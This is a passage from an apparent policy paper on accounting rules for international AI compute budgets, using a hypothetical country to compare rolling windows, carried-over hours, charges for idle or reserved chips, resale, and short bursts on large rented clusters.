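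Moving the window in larger steps avoids most of this work. Suppose the treaty limits use in any four consecutive quarters to 438 million chip-hours. A 60-day burst touches at most two quarters, and any two neighbouring quarters belong to some run of four. Velmark can therefore still run at most 304,000 chips for 60 days, and the account needs twelve figures instead of 1,095. The maximum is also unchanged for any other burst of up to nine months. The larger steps do allow two full bursts nine months apart instead of twelve, for example in late March and the following January, but the simpler records seem to justify this.

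MARCC chose another way to avoid resets. Since 2020, hours on its Blue Crab cluster have recharged gradually after use. The system tracks each group's recent use as a figure that decays exponentially, with a half-life of about a week. If a group with 100,000 hours uses 50,000 and then stops, its recent use falls to about 25,000 after one week and 12,500 after two.

A treaty could adapt this but would need different numbers. Under MARCC's rules, a group that always spent up to its limit could use its full quarterly allocation about every ten days. MARCC can tolerate that because its machine has a fixed size and heavy users drop down the queue. A country that rents chips abroad is not limited by the size of one machine.

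To match a cap of C chips, the account must hold C × h ÷ ln 2, where h is the half-life and ln 2 is about 0.69. Steady use of C chips then exactly balances the recharge. A country that starts with a full account can run C ÷ (1 − 2^(−t/h)) chips for a time t. With a half-life of 30 days, Velmark's account would hold 52 million chip-hours. It could run 100,000 chips for 30 days or 67,000 for 60, and there would be no reset date around which it could use two periods' budgets back to back.

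The account is also simpler to keep than a rolling window because it needs only one running figure. But it sets no fixed annual total. Starting from a full account, Velmark could use up to 490 million chip-hours in a year, 12% more than the cap would supply. A half-life is probably harder to negotiate, and to explain to a parliament, than a yearly limit.

### Carrying unused hours forward

If a treaty uses calendar periods, it must specify what happens to FLOP-hours left unused at the end of each period. Environmental and computing institutions have given nearly opposite answers.

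The EU's emissions trading system caps total emissions and requires companies to hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. According to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from ICAP, a forum of governments that run such systems, companies account for their emissions by calendar year and since 2008 have been free to save, or "bank", unused allowances for later years. ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023) gives the main argument for banking, that it rewards companies for cutting emissions early. Banking also gives holders of saved allowances a reason to want strict future limits, which raise the value of those allowances.

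The EU's experience also shows the danger, because so many unused allowances piled up that the EU created a reserve in 2015 to absorb some of them. When more than 1,096 million allowances are in circulation, the authorities hold back a number equal to 24% of the total from auctions over the next twelve months. Since 2023 they have also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a threshold.

Banking would be riskier for computing. If Velmark saved half its budget each year for four years, it would enter the fifth with 1.3 billion saved chip-hours, enough to run 912,000 chips for 60 days. The saved hours would also become more useful over time, because developers keep finding algorithms that get more from each operation.

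Most supercomputing centres let unused time expire. Pawsey carries nothing over from one quarter to the next. LCRC's *Allocation Expiration Policy* applies the same rule at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Some centres act before the time expires. Under the University of Sydney's *Sydney Scheme*, a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation loses 75% of what remains, though its leader can ask for the time back. Monash University warns researchers in its *Pawsey Fast Track Scheme* that a large unused balance may count against their next application.

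These centres want to keep an expensive machine busy, which is not an aim of a treaty that limits computing. If Velmark's hours expired on 31 December, its companies would have a reason to run low-value jobs in the last weeks of the year, and a stronger one if the treaty cut future budgets for low use. The ban on accumulating hours is worth copying, but it should be softened enough to prevent the year-end rush.

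One reasonable rule would let a country carry up to 10% of a period's budget into the next period only. With quarterly budgets, Velmark could save 11 million chip-hours, which would let it run 84,000 chips instead of 76,000 for 60 days of the next quarter. A rolling window doesn't need this rule because it has no end date when hours could be left over.

A US national laboratory handles uneven demand differently. As NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* explains, more and more of its users asked for allocations that varied from quarter to quarter, so it compares their use with their plans instead of with equal shares. A treaty could likewise let each country file a plan for uneven quarters before the year begins, with a maximum for any one quarter. If that maximum were 40% of the annual budget, Velmark could meet its October-to-December peak, running at most 122,000 chips for 60 days in that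 quarter. Other governments would also know in advance when it planned to do its heaviest computing.

### Borrowing and overruns

Borrowing means using hours from the next period's budget. The EU's emissions trading system does not let companies borrow, but the EU has allowed its member states to borrow some. *Regulation (EU) 2018/842* (2018) sets annual emission limits for each state in sectors that the original trading system leaves out, such as road transport and buildings. Under the 2018 version, a state could borrow up to 10% of the following year's allocation in each year from 2021 to 2025, and up to 5% in each year from 2026 to 2029.

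For Velmark, 10% of an annual budget is 44 million chip-hours, or 30,000 extra chips for 60 days. That is modest compared with what the length of the period already allows. The problem with borrowing is more political. ICAP warns that the companies least able to repay are likely to want to borrow most, and that borrowers gain a reason to favor weaker targets, or an end to the system that would erase their debts. States, unlike companies, can withdraw from a treaty, and a country with a large compute debt would have an obvious reason to do so.

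Lengthening the accounting period has much the same effect as allowing both banking and borrowing. ICAP compares a long compliance period to having no limit on either within that period. The carbon market that California shares with Québec began with a two-year period and has used three-year periods since 2015, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*. Under a three-year compute budget, Velmark could run 912,000 chips for 60 days, the same number as in the banking example, but could do so in the first two months without saving anything first.

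Some overruns will happen even if the treaty forbids borrowing from future budgets, if only because bills for rented chips arrive late. The simplest remedy is to subtract the excess from the next budget, but the treaty also needs a surcharge, because repaying only the excess would amount to borrowing with no limit and no interest. In the EU's emissions trading system, a company that hands in too few allowances has to pay €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still hand in the missing ones, and the authorities publish its name. The duty to make up the shortfall matters more than the fine, because a fine alone would let a rich company buy its way out of the limit.

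A compute treaty could deduct 1.5 chip-hours from the next period's budget for each chip-hour of overrun. If Velmark exceeded a quarterly budget of 109.5 million chip-hours by 5%, or 5.5 million, it would lose 8.2 million from the next quarter. The treaty should probably allow this only for small overruns, perhaps up to 5%, and treat larger ones as breaches. A later deduction cannot undo a training run, and a government that wanted a particular model badly enough might accept a year of reduced computing in exchange.

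Countries might also cover overruns with hours bought from others. The original Montreal Protocol allowed some transfers of production between countries if their combined production stayed within the limits and they notified the treaty's secretariat by the time of the transfer. The same notification rule would suit computing, since a country that had to announce a purchase before using the hours couldn't exceed its budget first and look for a seller later.

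Settlement has to be quick as well. In the EU's trading system, companies report a year's emissions by the end of the following March and hand in allowances by the end of September, so the account for a tonne emitted in January closes 20 months later. Settling the limits on member states takes far longer. *Compliance under the EU Effort Sharing Regulation*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, expects the decisive figures for 2021 to 2025 only towards the end of 2027. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. With quarterly budgets, a treaty could reasonably require a provisional account within a month of each quarter's end and deduct any overrun from the budget for the quarter then under way.

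### Periods in existing AI rules and proposals

The AI Diffusion Rule used three different periods. It based country allocations on a three-year roadmap, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said would make the rules more predictable for industry. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed small buyers 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, and required a buyer to notify BIS on reaching that amount.

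A buyer could have taken 1,700 chips in late December and another 1,700 in early January, but this timing would have gained little. Chips last for years, so a buyer who took the first batch in June would also have owned 3,400 in January. Chip-hours can't be saved for later, so the period boundary matters much more for a compute budget.

For companies with validated status, the limit rose quarter by quarter. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence think tank, lists the steps for each company in each country, here with approximate H100 equivalents:

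| By the end of | Limit in million TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| Any quarter of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

This quarterly limit was cumulative, which made it more flexible than Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) suggested by calling it strict. A company could carry unused allowance forward without limit (banking), but it couldn't use a later quarter's allowance early (borrowing).

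A compute budget derived from such a rising cap should rise in the same steps. If a company bought the maximum allowed at the start of each quarter, its chips could supply about 610 million chip-hours in 2025 and 5.1 billion over the three years. A single three-year budget would let the company use all 5.1 billion in 2025 on rented chips, more than eight times what its own chips could supply that year.

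Other proposals set periods for reporting rather than for a limit. Heim and Egan suggested that the US Commerce Department collect figures every six months on the amount of computing that cloud companies had contracted to each region, in order to notice trends such as a shift of small jobs to foreign clouds. Six months is adequate for that, but a 60-day burst could start and finish between two reports. Heim and Egan relied on separate checks of customers above a compute threshold to catch the largest runs.

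In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed much more frequent reporting. Their job logs would show when each job ran, and they suggest, as an example, a public disclosure every two weeks of how each company had divided its computing. Steady use of 50,000 chips comes to 16.8 million chip-hours in two weeks. A burst of 304,000 chips would use 102 million chip-hours in the same time, so a national report on that schedule would show it while most of the run was still ahead, provided the figures were reported honestly and auditors could check them.

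### Matching the period to the purpose

A year is about the right accounting period for limiting a country's total computing. It absorbs most swings in demand and fits the way companies plan and report. Applying the limit to every four consecutive quarters works better than applying it to each calendar year, because it stops a country from using two years' budgets back to back around New Year and takes only a little more bookkeeping.

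A government that cares mainly about large training runs needs a shorter period. By the T/t rule, a burst gains nothing once the period is as short as the burst, so the period should be no longer than the shortest run that would cause concern. For 60-day runs, that means about two months. Calendar quarters would be easier to administer, but they would let a 60-day run use one and a half times the cap within a quarter, or three times if it spans two quarters. If the treaty also sets a firm ceiling on simultaneous use, an annual budget becomes much safer, and negotiators could give countries the flexibility of a long period without allowing the sixfold burst.

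The reporting period should probably be much shorter than the accounting period. Fortnightly reports against an annual budget would let other governments react during a burst of computing, without forcing countries to spread their computing evenly over the year. Figures every six months are enough to judge whether budgets are too large or too small. Any change to the budgets should wait until the next accounting period, so that countries don't lose hours they have already committed to a job.

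## Counting idle chips and reserved hours

A compute budget also needs a rule for what counts as a used hour. A chip may be in storage, between jobs, or reserved all year for a customer who rarely uses it. A chip cap counts the chip the same way in each case, but a budget has to distinguish between them. If idle hours don't count against the budget, a country can hold far more capacity than its budget suggests. If they count as much as busy hours, the budget works like a cap again, because Velmark's 50,000 chips would use up all 438 million chip-hours without doing any work.

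### The states a chip can be in

A sensible treatment of each state would be:

| State of the chip | Does a chip cap count it? | Should a budget charge for it? |
|---|---|---|
| In storage or without power | Yes | No |
| Switched on but idle | Yes | No, while the cap stays in force |
| Kept as a spare | Yes | No at home; at a reduced rate if rented |
| Reserved by a foreign customer but unused | Yes, for the host state | Yes, at a reduced rate, to the renting state |
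| Running a job | Yes | Yes, in full, to the user's state |

The middle column assumes a cap like Velmark's, which covers every AI chip in the country. Otherwise, "installed" could be read as covering only chips in working data centres, which would let a country store any number of chips in warehouses.

Idle chips at home don't need to count against the budget as long as the cap remains, since the cap already limits how many a country can hold. Velmark's cap doesn't cover chips rented abroad, so if reserving them didn't count against the budget, only the price would limit how many it could reserve.

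Chips fail often enough in large training runs that operators deliberately keep spares idle. *Apertus* (2025), a report on language models trained on about 4,000 chips, describes setting aside extra machines so that a replacement was available as soon as one broke.

Determining when a chip is running is harder, because a job can hold a chip for hours while it waits for data or recovers from a crash. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) distinguishes this "execution-idle" state from having no job at all. Some loss of this kind is normal. In two later stages of Beam's training, 81% and 86% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

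A treaty could count a chip as running only while it is active. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a paper on sharing chips at universities, counts a machine as idle when its chips' utilisation stays below 5% for 30 minutes. But it seems simpler to count a chip's full capacity against the budget from when a job receives the chip until the job releases it. Scheduling software records both times, and nobody would have to argue about whether pauses count.

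That rule would charge for some hours in which the chips did no computing. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million job records from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. In 52.7% of them, the job received its chips but never became ready to compute. Most of the records were for small batch jobs, and about 92% of training jobs did become ready, so the 52.7% isn't an estimate of the chip-hours lost. Some of the waste is avoidable. When Zhang and Liao replayed the records and admitted the jobs most likely to start first, the share of the cluster's chips held by stuck jobs fell from 44% to 27%. Charging for these hours would give operators a reason to make such improvements.

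### How much capacity is idle

Some chips are idle because they have no electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in, TechRadar reported in November 2025. He blamed a shortage of finished buildings with power.

Amazon had the same problem a year later. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) draws on internal emails seen by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion in each following month. It was storing racks in warehouses because some of its US sites lacked the power to run them. If a rack of 72 chips costs about $4 million, $3 billion buys 54,000 chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents by rated 16-bit speed. Each month's delivery would be more than twice Velmark's cap, though presumably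 only part of it goes into storage. An Amazon spokesperson defended storing finished racks as "best business practice".

Chips in storage do not relieve the shortage of computing. Long Yue (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, reported that renting an Nvidia B200 chip cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, about 40% above the January low.

In China, computing capacity has sat idle for lack of customers in the right places. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, published by an Australian policy institute and written after November 2025, reports utilisation as low as 20–30% at some data centres in western provinces, against a government goal of more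 than 60%. Local governments had subsidised construction in places with cheap power but poor network links and few skilled workers. Neither article explains how its figures were measured. The 80% is an upper limit, and the 20–30% apparently covers data centres in general, including those without AI chips.

Measurements from individual clusters are more reliable, but some record the share of chips that jobs have claimed and others record how active the chips' circuits are, which can be very different. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster that Alibaba runs for 81 of its own departments. Jobs had claimed most of the chips, but in jobs that answered users' requests, the median activity of the compute circuits was only 6%. The cluster's users said they reserved extra chips for daily peaks, equipment failures and special events.

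University clusters often appear less busy. *DeepShare* (2026) describes one where research groups spent their monthly quotas in bursts and then left the chips idle while other jobs queued. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) sampled 319 chips at a university ten times a second and found that half of all jobs kept the compute circuits less than 5% active on average. Chips may sit idle the most in interactive coding sessions like those in *NotebookOS* (2025), where users hold a chip while they write and think. By contrast, large training jobs in *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster devoted to language models, kept their chips busy almost all the time.

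| Source | Chips and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 155,410 chips at Alibaba, six months of 2025 | Share claimed by jobs with guaranteed access | 68% |
| Li and colleagues | The same chips | Share claimed by all jobs | 93% |
| *DeepShare* | 219 university chips, one week | Average compute utilisation | 19.8% |
| *NotebookOS* | Interactive sessions, three months | Share of reserved time in use | Under 19% |
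| *SAKURAONE* | Jobs on 17 to 32 machines | Median utilisation | 98.4% |

The 7% idle share in Dean and Larsen's proposal for public reports on computing is hypothetical. It comes from their example of what an AI company might disclose, with 64% of its computing going to research on capabilities, 19% to customers and 7% idle. Their useful definition of idle computing covers spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Alibaba's cluster also had 7% of its chips unclaimed once the low-priority jobs were included, but the match is a coincidence. Alibaba's figure leaves out chips that jobs had claimed but weren't using.

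Alibaba's shares are the most useful of these numbers for setting a budget because they measure how many chips jobs hold, which is what the budget would count. An assumed occupancy of 80% falls about halfway between 68% and 93% and looks reasonable for a mixed national fleet. It may be too low for a country that mostly trains large models. Li and colleagues left out the training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

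The assumed occupancy has to match the rule for counting chip-hours. At 80% occupancy, Velmark's budget is 350 million chip-hours if idle chips at home don't count. If the treaty counted them at a quarter of the full rate, Velmark would need 372 million to keep using its chips as before.

### Why idle chips still matter

An idle chip with power and a network connection can start work within minutes, whereas a new chip has to come from a manufacturer, perhaps with an export licence, and be installed in a data centre with enough electricity. If Velmark's chips are busy 60% of the time, it has 20,000 idle chips on average. At 40% efficiency, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months without Velmark adding chips or cutting its other computing.

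This overstates how easily a country could use idle chips, because they are usually scattered. Li and colleagues tested how many 128-chip jobs could run on Alibaba's idle chips. Its idle A100s, an older Nvidia model, could run eight such jobs if the chips could be anywhere in the cluster, but none if each job's chips had to share a network switch, which makes communication between them faster. An operator can move or stop other jobs to bring idle chips together, and a government in a hurry would probably insist on it. But 40% of the tasks in Alibaba's cluster were critical to the business and couldn't be moved in the ordinary way.

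Stored chips take longer to bring into use. Amazon's racks lack electricity, and changing the accounting rules would not supply it. Still, a government could divert power from factories to chips it already had, while it might be unable to get more chips. China's empty data centres are closer to being ready. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone compares them to "dark fibre", optical cable that lies unused until demand catches up, and says operators can refit them for new services. One new centre in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving free computing vouchers to local technology firms.

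Any treaty meant to guard against sudden increases in computing has to track the stock of chips as well as their use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing both. Its draft treaty limits the size of training runs, tracks chips from production onwards, and bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, even if nobody has switched the chips on.

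### How fishing limits deal with idle boats

Fisheries regulators have faced the same problem for decades. European Union law defines fishing effort as a vessel's capacity multiplied by its activity, which regulators often measure in kilowatt-days, or engine power times days at sea. A boat with a 400-kilowatt engine that fishes for 100 days uses 40,000 kilowatt-days. A kilowatt-day is like a chip-hour, with engine power in place of rated speed. A boat in harbour uses no kilowatt-days, but its owner can send it back to sea when prices rise. Fisheries managers call this unused potential "latent effort".

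The EU's 2008 plan for rebuilding cod stocks gave member states annual ceilings on fishing effort, measured in kilowatt-days, based on how much their fleets had fished in the mid-2000s. Boats that had stayed in harbour added nothing to the ceiling. The EU separately limits the total tonnage and engine power of each country's fleet, whether or not the boats fish, which restricts how much fishing would be possible if the effort limit failed.

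In 2004, US regulators took a different approach to latent effort in New England's fishery for cod, haddock and similar fish, where boats held permits for more days at sea than they used. The regulators calculated a baseline for each boat from its busiest qualifying year between 1996 and 2001. Owners could use 60% of the baseline freely and the other 40% only under tighter conditions. They kept any days above the baseline on paper but couldn't use them, so old, unused rights couldn't all come back into use at once.

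The European combination of two limits suits computing better than a baseline from past use, which has the same drawbacks as a budget set at past occupancy. Chip use also changes too fast for a record several years old to be a fair guide. Keeping a cap on the chips alongside the budget would limit latent computing without anyone having to judge why a chip was idle. The cap is needed more for chips than for boats, because an idle chip may need only a command to start working, while a boat that has been in harbour for years needs repairs and a crew.

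Neither fishing limit deals with capacity reserved abroad, which is outside the renting country's cap. For that, commercial contracts are a better guide.

### How cloud companies and computing centres charge for unused time

Amazon, Microsoft and Google generally charge for reserved cloud capacity whether or not the customer uses it. A customer can reserve machines in a particular location and pays roughly the normal hourly rate from the start of the reservation. Larger deals often work the same way. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in 2025 that most of its revenue came from "take-or-pay" contracts, in which customers commit to paying for capacity over several years even if they leave the chips idle.

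The bill for a reservation is a poor record of how much the chips were used. If Velmark's companies reserve 20,000 chips for a year at $5 per chip-hour, they pay $876 million whether the chips are busy 55% or 100% of the time. A treaty would need records of actual use, which cloud companies can keep for each customer, as Heim and Egan note.

Cloud companies also sell discounts that sound like reservations but don't set aside any chips. Under Amazon's Savings Plans, for example, a customer commits to spending a certain amount per hour for one or three years in return for a lower price, but Amazon doesn't guarantee that machines will be available. A budget should count only contracts that give the customer a claim on actual chips, starting from the date those chips become available.

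Supercomputing centres usually charge a job for the machines it holds and for how long, regardless of how much computation it does. A job scheduled for 24 hours that finishes in ten normally uses ten hours of its group's allocation. Advance reservations are different because nobody else can use the machines. NERSC, a large US government computing centre, charges a project for the whole reservation even if its jobs don't fill it. Slurm, the scheduling software that many centres use, divides the unused time in a shared reservation equally among the users entitled to it. If two users reserve a machine and neither runs a job, the accounts show each as having used half the time.

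Departments using Alibaba's internal cluster pay more for guaranteed chips than for chips that Alibaba may reclaim at short notice. The price difference puts a value on having chips available, apart from the value of running them. A treaty can make the same distinction by deducting some FLOP-hours from a budget when chips are available and more when they are used.

Reservations don't always lead to waste. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared research network with more than 1,400 chips. After the network introduced reservations for its A100s, its average utilisation rose from about 21% to 31%. When chips are scarce, a reservation can match a user with a machine they would otherwise have missed, so the treaty shouldn't count every reservation as hoarding.

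### Three ways to charge Velmark

Suppose Velmark's companies reserve 20,000 H100-equivalents abroad for a year and use them 55% of the time. The reservation comes to:

- 20,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 175.2 million chip-hours reserved
- 175.2 million × 55% = 96.4 million used
- 175.2 million − 96.4 million = 78.8 million unused

If r is the rate for unused hours, the charge is

charge = used hours + r × unused hours

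A treaty that counts only running hours sets r at 0, and one that counts all reserved hours sets it at 1. The table also shows an intermediate rate of 25%. It uses Velmark's full-year budget of 438 million chip-hours. The last two columns show how much one reserved hour takes from that budget if Velmark leaves it idle, and how much more it takes if Velmark runs a job in it.

| Rule | Charge (million chip-hours) | Left in the budget | Chips that this would run all year | Cost of leaving an hour idle | Extra cost of running it |
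|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running hours only | 96.4 | 341.6 | 39,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All reserved hours | 175.2 | 262.8 | 30,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Unused hours at 25% | 116.1 | 321.9 | 36,750 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Charging only for running hours measures computing most accurately, but it allows hoarding without any charge to the treaty budget. Velmark could reserve 200,000 chips and lose nothing from its budget until it used them. The expense is some restraint, since the 78.8 million unused hours in the example cost $394 million at $5 each. A company would try to avoid that expense, but a government might regard it as cheap insurance. Chinese firms' rush to reserve capacity in November 2026 suggests that hoarding is a practical concern.

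The same rule gives users the strongest reason to under-report. Every running hour that Velmark falsely reports as idle saves it a full chip-hour. If its companies reported 45% use instead of 55%, they would save 17.5 million chip-hours, enough to run 2,000 chips for a year. Their invoices would not change, so inspectors would have to check claims that chips were idle against other records.

Counting all reserved hours against the budget removes both problems. A reserved chip uses the same amount of the budget whether it is idle or busy, so no one gains by misreporting its use, and hoarding quickly uses up the budget. This is also the easiest rule to administer, because the number of chips reserved and the length of the reservation are in the customer's contract.

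But once the hours are counted against Velmark's budget, running jobs in them uses no more of it. Its companies would have 78.8 million chip-hours to fill and little reason not to use them for low-value jobs. That wouldn't break the treaty, but it would waste electricity and could nearly double the computing done on those chips. The rule also penalises companies for keeping spares or preparing for busy periods. Some would switch to renting by the hour, which works only if a cloud company has chips available when they need them.

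A reduced rate for unused hours seems the best compromise. At 25%, Velmark loses 19.7 million chip-hours for holding capacity it didn't use, which is noticeable but not ruinous. It still has a reason not to run pointless jobs, because each hour of them uses another 0.75 chip-hours of its budget. Reporting 45% use instead of 55% would save 13.1 million chip-hours instead of 17.5 million, so the temptation to cheat is smaller but still strong. A higher rate would reduce that temptation further and discourage hoarding more, but it would also weaken the reason not to run pointless jobs.

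The 25% rate for idle chips is a judgement, but it is high enough to prevent a large standing reserve. Under an annual budget, Velmark could rent 254,000 chips and run 304,000 in total for 60 days. It might reserve the rented chips for the whole year to guarantee access to them. At the 25% rate, leaving them idle for the other 305 days would count as 465 million chip-hours, which is more than Velmark's whole budget. Velmark could still rent the chips for only the 60 days, so the rate does little to limit short rentals.

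Spares probably don't need an exemption. If Velmark kept 1,000 of its 20,000 rented chips as spares and never used them, the charge would be 2.2 million chip-hours, or half a percent of its annual budget. An exemption would save Velmark little and give companies a reason to label other idle chips as spares.

The treaty should also avoid revoking reservations or cutting future budgets because of low use, since such rules encourage users to run jobs just to keep an allocation. Beijing has repeated its demand that data centres reach at least 60% utilisation, according to The Strategist. An operator stuck at 30% could meet that target by running any jobs at all. Even if the treaty counts idle hours sensibly, electricity contracts can push companies to keep chips busy. Long Yue reports that Amazon tracks "use it or lose it" clauses, under which it could lose its share of grid capacity if a project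 falls behind schedule.

### Resold hours

A company that has reserved too much capacity can often resell some of it. The resold hours should be charged to the home state of the company that holds the right to use the chips. Suppose Velmark's companies resell 40 million of their 78.8 million unused hours to a company in a third country and give up any claim to them. Velmark is no longer charged for those hours, so its total charge falls from 116.1 million chip-hours to 106.1 million. If the buyer runs jobs for 30 million of the hours and leaves 10 million idle, its home state is charged 32.5 million chip-hours.

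Sometimes the seller keeps the right to take the chips back. Under Alibaba's Standby arrangement, departments with guaranteed chips release them temporarily to lower-priority jobs and recover them when needed. If Velmark resold hours on those terms, the hours the buyer ran should count in full against the budget of the buyer's state. The 25% charge should still count against Velmark's budget, because Velmark could take the chips back at short notice. Velmark would still have a reason to release them, since it would earn rent and use no more of its budget than if it left them idle.

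When hours are sold for use on different hardware, the total computing capacity has to stay the same. New England's fishing regulators let boats lease days at sea to other boats, but only if the receiving boat's engine was at most 20% more powerful, because a day on a bigger boat catches more fish. Chip-hours in H100-equivalents already adjust for speed, so a seller that gives up 1,000 hours on an H100 can pass on only about 440 hours on a GB300, using the ratio of the chips' 16-bit speeds.

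Resale also makes invoices less reliable. A cloud company may let a second customer use chips that Velmark has reserved and left idle, and then bill both customers for the same hour. Adding up their invoices would count that hour twice. The treaty's records need to show which job ran on which chip, and only one state should be charged in full for any hour. Charges for unused reservations should appear on a separate line so that they stay out of the totals for running hours. That line would also show how much foreign capacity each country had reserved but not used.

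## Limiting short rentals of very large clusters

An annual budget lets a country use a year's computing in a few weeks. Suppose Velmark's developers rent 608,000 H100-equivalents abroad for 30 days, about 12 times the number Velmark may install. This uses the year's entire budget of 438 million chip-hours. Velmark's own 50,000 chips must then serve foreign customers all year or stand idle.

Velmark could pay for much of the burst by renting out its home chips. Over twelve months they supply 438 million chip-hours, as many as Velmark rents, so at equal prices the income would cover the bill. The accounting formula gives U = 438 + 438 − 438 = 438 million chip-hours. Velmark has in effect exchanged a year's use of its own chips for a month on a cluster twelve times as large, while staying within its cap and budget.

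### What the burst changes

The total computation stays the same, but the work finishes much sooner. Heim and Egan allowed 48,000 H100s and 60 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The same run would take less than five days on 608,000 chips.

| | 50,000 chips for a year | 608,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 438 million | 438 million |
| FLOP at 40% efficiency | 6.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
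| Time for one run of 10^26 FLOP on all the chips | 58 days | 4.7 days |
| FLOP performed in the first 14 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The last row shows how little time other governments would have. With fortnightly reports, they would learn of the steady country's first large run when it was about a quarter done. By the time the first report on the burst arrived, Velmark could have finished two runs of 10^26 FLOP and nearly completed a third. Quarterly accounts would come too late for the cloud company to stop the burst by cutting Velmark off. If the burst began on the first day of a quarter and the account came a month after the quarter ended, the account would arrive about three months after the last chip had stopped.

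### Whether anyone could rent 608,000 chips

Clusters of this size exist or are under construction. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. In 2025, the developer Crusoe said each building at its site in Abilene, Texas, could run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on one network. Eight such buildings would hold 400,000 chips, or about a million H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Velmark's burst would use about 4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026.

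A government could also afford the burst, which would cost $2.2 billion at $5 per chip-hour. Renting B200s would cost less. By CSIS's conversion, each B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so Velmark would need about 268,000 of them. At Long Yue's October 2026 price of $6.01 an hour for a B200, that would cost $1.2 billion for the month.

The main obstacle to short rentals is that the biggest clusters already have tenants. CoreWeave's customers commit for several years, and the ByteDance leases that CSIS expected in Malaysia also look long-term. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so ByteDance's 628 megawatts could power about 450,000 H100s, or provide more computing with newer chips. ByteDance was therefore on course to rent abroad on nearly Velmark's scale, but for years at a time.

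Products for short rentals are far smaller. Amazon sells fixed-term reservations called Capacity Blocks, and in 2025 a single block could contain up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s. Velmark would need almost 1,200 blocks. It also couldn't count on idle chips. Only 7% of the chips in Alibaba's internal cluster were unclaimed. If that share held everywhere, 608,000 free chips would require a total of 8.7 million, more than half of the world's stock in January 2026, and the free chips would be scattered over hundreds of sites.

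Velmark probably could not rent 608,000 chips next week. It could perhaps book them six months ahead, or take over a new data centre for a month before the permanent tenant moved in. Amazon alone expected GB300 deliveries worth about 120,000 H100-equivalents a month in late 2026, so about five months of deliveries would be enough. A friendly government with large clusters of its own could also lend Velmark the chips. The need to book ahead helps a treaty, because the contract would exist well before the computing started.

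Smaller bursts are much easier to arrange. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days costs $360 million at $5 per chip-hour and provides enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Any rule negotiators design around the twelvefold case should also work for this smaller rental.

### How far a training run can be compressed

Even with the chips, Velmark might not be able to use all of them to train one model. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to correct the model's parameters, and apply the correction before the next step begins. A larger cluster can process larger batches, so the run needs fewer steps, but beyond some batch size, larger batches stop reducing the number of steps.

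McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) with this equation:

(S ÷ Smin − 1) × (E ÷ Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E is the amount of data the model processes to reach a given quality. Smin and Emin are their lowest possible values. A developer that accepts 10% more data than the minimum needs 11 times the minimum number of steps. With twice the minimum data, it needs only twice the minimum steps. Compared with the first case, the second cuts the steps by a factor of 5.5 but uses 82% more computation. No batch is large enough to cut the steps by a factor of 12.

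The result depends on the developer's starting batch size. With batches small enough that the run needs only 2% more data than the minimum, it takes 51 times the minimum number of steps. Cutting those steps twelvefold then takes about 29% more computation. A burst can therefore use the same total FLOP as a slower run, but it would produce a weaker model because some of the computation goes into shortening the run.

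Equipment failures are also a bigger problem on larger clusters. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 608,000 H100s would be interrupted every five minutes. Engineers can replace a failed machine without restarting everything, but the losses and the extra communication would lower efficiency. At 30% efficiency instead of 40%, the burst would yield 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

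The technical limits matter much less if Velmark splits the cluster. It could train six models at once, each using about 100,000 chips and slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. It could also run thousands of small experiments, or use most of the chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, as Reflection AI did with Beam. This work is easy to spread over many chips and sites because the attempts are largely independent. The limits make a single enormous run in 30 days doubtful, but they would not prevent Velmark from using up its budget.

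### Chinese developers on rented chips

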